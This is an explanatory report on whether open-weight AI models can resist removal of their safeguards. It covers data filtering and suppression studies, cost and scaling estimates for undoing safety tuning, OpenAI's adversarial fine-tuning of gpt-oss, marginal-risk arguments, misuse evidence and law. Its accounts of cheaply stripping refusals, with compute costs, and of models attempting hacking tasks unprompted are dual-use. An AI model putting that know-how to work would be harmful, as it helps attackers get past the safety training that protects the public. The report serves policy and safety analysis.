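The 10,000-step figure now needs a large qualification. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved that missing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. With little compute, they also erased the advantage that the filtered Deep Ignorance models had shown in tests. A filtered model still lacks the knowledge at release, so somebody who removes only its refusals gains little. But developers cannot assume that a result from one kind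 of fine-tuning will hold for others.

Better filters may help remove dangerous passages from otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. Token filtering left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in computation.

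Token filtering also made refusals more precise. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. By Steil's reasoning about the Xbox, refusing ordinary questions would give more people a reason to modify the model.

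### The price of three years

The 2026 essay on biological risk that compared tamper resistance to designing a clock estimates what it would take to keep the computing cost of removal above $10,000 for three years. All the figures that follow are rough.

If the cost of removing a safeguard falls by a factor of r each year, removal must cost $10,000 × r³ today to still cost $10,000 in three years. The essay uses two values of r, based on estimates by Epoch AI. The first is about 1.4, the yearly improvement in computing performance per dollar. The second is 4.2, which multiplies that rate by the roughly threefold yearly reduction in the computing needed for a given result as training methods improve.

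| Yearly fall in cost | Fall over three years | Cost of removal needed today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold | about $27,000 |
| 4.2-fold | 74-fold | about $740,000 |

The faster rate may be too high for this purpose. It measures how quickly the cost of training a new model to a given standard falls, and someone altering an old model can use only some of the improvements that lower that cost. But Rosati and colleagues showed that progress in removing safeguards can come in sudden jumps.

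The essay puts the cost of undoing Deep Ignorance's safeguard at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour Hyperstack charged for each older GPU, that comes to $68. Newer GPUs cost more, so $200 is a reasonable upper figure for the test. But the filtered models withstood that test, so somebody could spend $200 on such fine-tuning without fully removing the safeguard. Other methods may succeed for less.

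From a starting cost of $200, a safeguard would have to become about 140 times more expensive to remove under the slower fall in costs, and about 3,700 times under the faster one. Deep Ignorance improved on earlier safeguards by a little more than a factor of ten. The slower case would take about two more advances of that size, and the faster case between three and four.

The $10,000 threshold is arbitrary. The essay concedes that anyone who can pay for the laboratory work behind a biological weapon may not mind spending another $10,000 on computing. Any safeguard is also limited because nobody will pay more to alter a model than to train an equivalent one without the safeguard. The essay's example is Evo 2, a model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text at an estimated cost of $10 million. The cost of training an equivalent model would fall below $100,000 in just over three years at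 the faster rate and in nearly fourteen years at the slower rate.

Microsoft could be satisfied with the Xbox One's lock because it outlasted the console's sales. But a safeguard that protects an open-weight model for three years is useful only if people use that time to prepare, because the model will be no less dangerous when the safeguard fails.

### Do larger models resist longer?

The Deep Ignorance models were small, and the cost of altering a larger model depends heavily on how much resistance grows with size. The essay uses the formula C = C₀ × (N/N₀)^k, where C₀ is the known cost of removal for a model with N₀ parameters and C is the cost for a model with N. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to alter if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

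Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, these are the values of k that would keep removal above $10,000 for three years:

| Model size | k needed if costs fall 1.4-fold a year | k needed if costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion parameters | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters (the size of Kimi K3) | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The value of k could be near 1 without any progress in safeguards. The computation needed for each token of fine-tuning grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use, so k is about 1 if the amount of fine-tuning needed stays the same. The last row is probably too optimistic, because K3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time and may take less computation to alter than its size implies.

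Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because fine-tuning and running such models takes substantial computing and expertise. Some of these researchers work for Z.ai, which publishes large open models and benefits from this conclusion, but the models do require these resources.

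According to the essay, nobody had published measurements of how resistance changes with model size. Two studies now provide some for small models. Rathi and Radford tested filtered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that larger ones needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to regain medical knowledge. Because the original training grows so quickly with size, a smaller share can still mean more fine-tuning in total. RMU, an older method, weakened faster than filtering as models grew, so filtering's advantage over it increased.

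Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. Every 50 steps during pre-training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents, then carried on with ordinary training. They counted the tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
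|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

These figures give a rough estimate of k. The largest model is about 9 times the size of the smallest, so each token takes about 9 times as much compute. With suppression, the number of tokens also rises 5.4-fold, so total compute is about 49 times as high and k is about 1.8. With filtering alone, the number of tokens falls slightly and k is about 0.9.

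If those trends continued, filtering alone would meet the essay's target only for a model of K3's size, and only if costs fell at the slower rate. Suppression would nearly meet it for a model with 700 billion parameters, even if costs fell at the faster rate.

The starting cost matters as much as the growth, though, and it was tiny in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. A common rule of thumb is that fine-tuning takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Undoing suppression in the largest model would then take about half a minute on a modern GPU and cost roughly two cents at Hyperstack's price. If the cost starts at two cents instead of $200, the same growth brings it to only about $2,000 at 700 billion parameters. Both figures come from extending a trend far beyond the models that anyone has tested.

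The two figures, two cents and $200, are so far apart partly because they come from different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted a safeguard as undone once the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, which probably takes much less learning than answering hard questions about particular facts. They also trained each model only once, weakened the suppression slightly for the largest model, and did not try every kind of tampering. Suppression also harmed the models' knowledge of biology, though less than RMU did at the two largest sizes.

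The trend may well weaken, because larger models learn more from each example and may be able to work out missing facts from related material that the filter left in. Size does not seem to make refusals harder to remove. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters stopped refusing about as completely as small ones.

### One buyer for everyone

These estimates concern only the first person to remove a safeguard, the F in the formula for DVDs. If that person spends $10,000 and shares the result with 10,000 people, the cost is a dollar each.

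To teach a model something it never learned, somebody has to pay for good training material as well as computing. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP questions and training texts cost over $200,000 to produce, a thousand times the essay's figure for computing. They think a suitable collection for fine-tuning alone might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that dangerous material would be harder to obtain than their harmless substitute. Removing refusals avoids this expense because the model already has the knowledge.

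The need to obtain the filtered-out data may turn out to be the strongest argument for data filtering, but it is the part researchers have measured least. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether obtaining the data would be a serious obstacle. The data can also be copied, so one person could collect it and share it with everyone else.

### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, covering training data, training methods, testing, gradual release and tracking modified models. They accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The practical aim is to make removal burdensome, but they doubt that even this is achievable, because thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

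Filtering training data poses several problems. A filter that works in English may miss the same facts in other languages. A developer may also discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes careful selection of training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep models harmless after modification.

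Testing is another weak point. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, OpenAI was the only developer of a leading open-weight model to have reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. Without such tests, a developer may spend money on a safeguard that only looks strong.

Some researchers are looking beyond training. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) sets out theoretical limits on methods that try to slow down retraining, and suggests cryptography and changes to the design of models as more promising directions. Casper and colleagues discuss three possibilities that resemble device locks more closely than safety tuning does:

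- The developer could keep part of the model on its own server, so that users depend on the company each time they run it. This is slow, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing part.
- The developer could tie the model to particular secure chips. Users would need specialised hardware, which many could not afford.
- The developer could publish the weights in encrypted form and keep the exclusive ability to prepare users' requests for them. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than K3 has.

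With any of these, the developer would keep some control after release, as Apple and Sony do. But users could not run the whole model independently, so it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues see these arrangements mainly as temporary steps that would let a developer watch for misuse before deciding whether to publish the full weights.

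## Release decisions that assume removal: gpt-oss and after

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to keep safety tuning in place once other people have the weights. A developer can instead assume that somebody will remove it, and work out before release what the model could do without it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it published on 5 August 2025 along with the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

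Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these figures describe only the released version, which attackers can change.

OpenAI researchers made altered versions of gpt-oss-120b and kept them private. In one version, they reduced the refusal rate to almost zero, and the model could still answer difficult science questions. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

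OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to "High", a level of dangerous capability defined in its own safety rules. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking:

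| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on the stages of creating a threat | worse | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | worse | clearly better |

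The test with written answers shows why it matters which version a developer examines. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

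OpenAI altered only its own model, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get out of the other open models. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, but it doesn't show that any of these models was safe.

Training gpt-oss for hacking had almost no effect on its hacking ability. Its small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Without hints, no model, including o3, completed any of five small simulated network attacks. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, much as with Kimi K3 a year later. The original model failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

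Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts while privately searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model stayed below High in both subjects. OpenAI then released the weights.

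### What METR could check

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to comment on the method before it ran the final experiments. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

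In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The ninth may be the request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR considers only partly met.

OpenAI told METR that it had fixed thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far below High the altered gpt-oss was, though it may have been close. The altered model did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests. In July 2025, shortly before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

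OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers or companies with more resources than the paper assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the result. Someone else could misuse this much more capable model, even though neither company intended harm.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI's decision relied partly on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and sources allow. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, because withholding gpt-oss protects few people if attackers can already download a model that is nearly as capable.

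If every developer reasons this way, small improvements can add up to a dangerous model. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, the best open model scores 70, and everyone considers an improvement of 5% acceptable. The next model scores 73.5 and becomes the new point of comparison. If each later model also improves by 5%, the seventh scores about 98 and the eighth about 103, which is above the danger threshold even though no developer exceeded the accepted 5%.

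Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk too, because a series of releases could otherwise reach High or worse without a clear jump in risk from any one release. OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute limit of this kind, so the fact that nobody outside the company knows where it is matters more.

Open models have improved quickly since then. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete even the easy simulated attacks without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally take over a small simulated network by itself. The tests differed, but not enough to explain the whole improvement. A developer that compares a new model with K3 can now describe a model much better at hacking than gpt-oss as a small addition to what open models can already do.

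The result also depends on whether developers compare a new model with open or closed ones. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker might get from a closed model with clever prompts. But OpenAI can close the attacker's account, so open and closed models with equal scores can pose different risks. The same problem applies to Moonshot's rule for K3.1 Pro.

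A developer could avoid the rising baseline by comparing each model with what people can do without any AI, much as Tech Against Terrorism did in its pilot.

### Should developers publish a removal test?

Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, asked developers in July 2026 to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and to publish the results. If the attempt succeeds and the model is highly capable, Hadley thinks the developer may need to control the release or not release the model at all. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

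OpenAI had published one almost a year earlier. Wallace and colleagues reported removing almost all of gpt-oss-120b's refusals, then measured what the model could do in biology and hacking. But Hadley seems to be right about the rest of the industry, since Casper and colleagues knew of no other example from a leading developer.

OpenAI's test also did not fully answer Hadley's question. It showed that OpenAI's staff could remove the refusals using the company's best methods, but it did not show how little money or skill an outsider would need. It also did not cover most of the terrorist activities that concern Hadley, such as planning an attack or avoiding the police.

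Still, Hossain and colleagues' tests already suggest that removal will work. Models differ much more in what they can do after removal, so those capabilities are the result most worth publishing. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. A developer that cannot afford to do this could at least remove its model's refusals and repeat its ordinary tests.

### Opening a model in stages

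In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should open a model only as far as evidence of its safety allows, rather than choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They found no common standard for this decision, so one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous. Meta, for example, released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

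In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma suggest deciding separately how open to make each component of an AI system, such as its training data, source code, weights and operating records. For example, a developer could let outsiders study the training data but keep the weights private. This would help them investigate the model without letting them remove its safety tuning.

Many developers publish the weights but keep the training data secret. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that outsiders can then test a model for flaws and adjust its behaviour, but cannot trace a flaw to the data that caused it or rebuild the model without it. They can still strip out the safeguards, so the usual form of openness is better suited to removing a safeguard than to repairing one.

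Gradual release, however slow, offers protection only until the developer publishes the weights. It also works badly if competitors publish similar models immediately, because impatient customers and attackers can use those instead.

### The case for open release

Kimi K3's release turned this argument into a public dispute between companies. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, technology companies replied with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to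 EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied ever having advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

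The practical arguments for open weights are strong. A hospital or law firm can analyse confidential documents without sending them to an AI company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites such work and authorised security testing as reasons to keep open models available. Researchers can retrain a model and study the result. Hadley worries about terrorists but also supports open models, because they let countries that will never build a leading AI company run capable systems under their own laws.

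Other defenders worry about concentrated power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing it the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) defends them as a tool for activists who oppose authoritarian governments. A government can order a company to close an activist's account, but it cannot easily disable a model on the activist's own computer.

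Most of these benefits do not require anyone to remove a model's refusals to help with weapons. A hospital that needs privacy, or a small country that needs independence from foreign suppliers, would lose almost nothing if developers could make those refusals permanent. The conflict arises because developers don't know how to give people control over a model without also letting them remove its safeguards.

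The argument about power also has limits. Nobel and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and that outsiders without the training data could not build a true successor to its model. People who rely on open weights still depend on a few wealthy companies for the next version.

Another argument is that restrictions would move the risk elsewhere. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese. If the United States banned its own, people would download the Chinese models instead, and American researchers would have less influence over the safety of the models people use. Hedlin wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that deliver open models that meet set standards for performance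 and safety.

This is a good argument against a unilateral American ban, but a weaker one for the spending. Hedlin expects American researchers to develop safeguards that people cannot easily strip out, but independent tests have not yet found one that works. Even if the researchers succeeded, an attacker could choose a less protected model from elsewhere. A safer American model would reduce harm mainly if it persuaded other developers to adopt the same methods, or if ordinary users switched to it and made the less safe models unprofitable.

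Hedlin also argues that the United States and China would agree on common rules more easily if both published advanced open models. Such an agreement would address displacement directly, because neither country's developers could gain by ignoring the rules. It would have to come before a dangerous release, since neither government could recall the weights.

### Evidence of harm

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to AI services (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The software worked faster and more persistently than people but exploited familiar weaknesses. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks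 it had seen.

The notice is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it does not include how many of the attacks involved these models or whether anyone had modified the models. The attackers may not have needed to modify models like Kimi K3 and gpt-oss, which attempted hacking tasks without modification. Making refusals harder to remove would not prevent attacks that use a model that never refused hacking requests.

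Attackers also misuse closed models. In 2026, Lawfare, a website about law and national security, described a hacker who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. In a report on 832 accounts, Anthropic found that 67.3% had used its AI to write malware. But Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid monitoring. Known cases therefore overstate how much closed models are misused compared with open ones.

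There is even less evidence about modified models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground markets sold custom models and models that no longer followed their restrictions. This shows demand, but not how much damage the buyers did. Nobel and colleagues describe a criminal chatbot, built on the open model GPT-J, that wrote malware and convincing fraudulent emails. GPT-J had no safety tuning, so the harm did not come from removing safeguards.

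By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which somebody used AI for practical help. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley does not say how many involved modified models, or how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against taking this as proof of safety. A rare catastrophe could happen without warning. For more common crimes, the lack of documented cases is slightly more reassuring, because police who seize a suspect's computer could find a modified model on it. But trials take years, and investigators may not record which model a suspect used or whether it was modified.

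In tests of gpt-oss, removing the safety tuning made no difference to hacking, where the model already cooperated, but raised its score on written questions about biological threats from zero to above that of experts. This suggests that removal is most likely to matter in subjects where the original model knows a lot and usually refuses, so developers and regulators should look for harm from modified models mainly there.

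### What the law requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight models but exempts many of them from some paperwork. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

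California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that develops such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting. Neither law prohibits publishing weights or requires safety tuning that nobody can remove.

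According to Nobel and colleagues, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety certifications that no developer of an advanced open-weight model could satisfy, because nobody can monitor or update every copy after release. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Later laws rely mostly on disclosure, which open-weight developers can provide.

Someone who removes a model's safety tuning has few duties under any of these laws. Under European Commission guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A GPU that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 2.3 million hours, which would cost roughly $4.6 million at Hyperstack's price. By comparison, Lermen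 and colleagues' experiment cost under $200. California's law likewise covers only people who use enough computing to train an advanced model themselves.

The original developer is responsible for assessing foreseeable risks before release. For a model covered by the EU's systemic-risk rules, those should include the risk that somebody will modify it. These laws do not make the developer responsible for everything people later do with a modified copy. Someone who uses the copy for fraud or an attack commits the same crime as with any other tool. It is much less certain whether a victim could also win damages from the original developer or from the person who published the modified copy, and no court appears to have settled the question.

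A licence gives the developer little extra control. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people change the model and share the result. Meta's licence was stricter, and Nobel and colleagues thought in 2024 that a version of Llama without safeguards probably violated it. But Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models despite the licence's ban on military use. To enforce a licence, the developer has to find the person who broke it and bring a case in a country whose courts will help.
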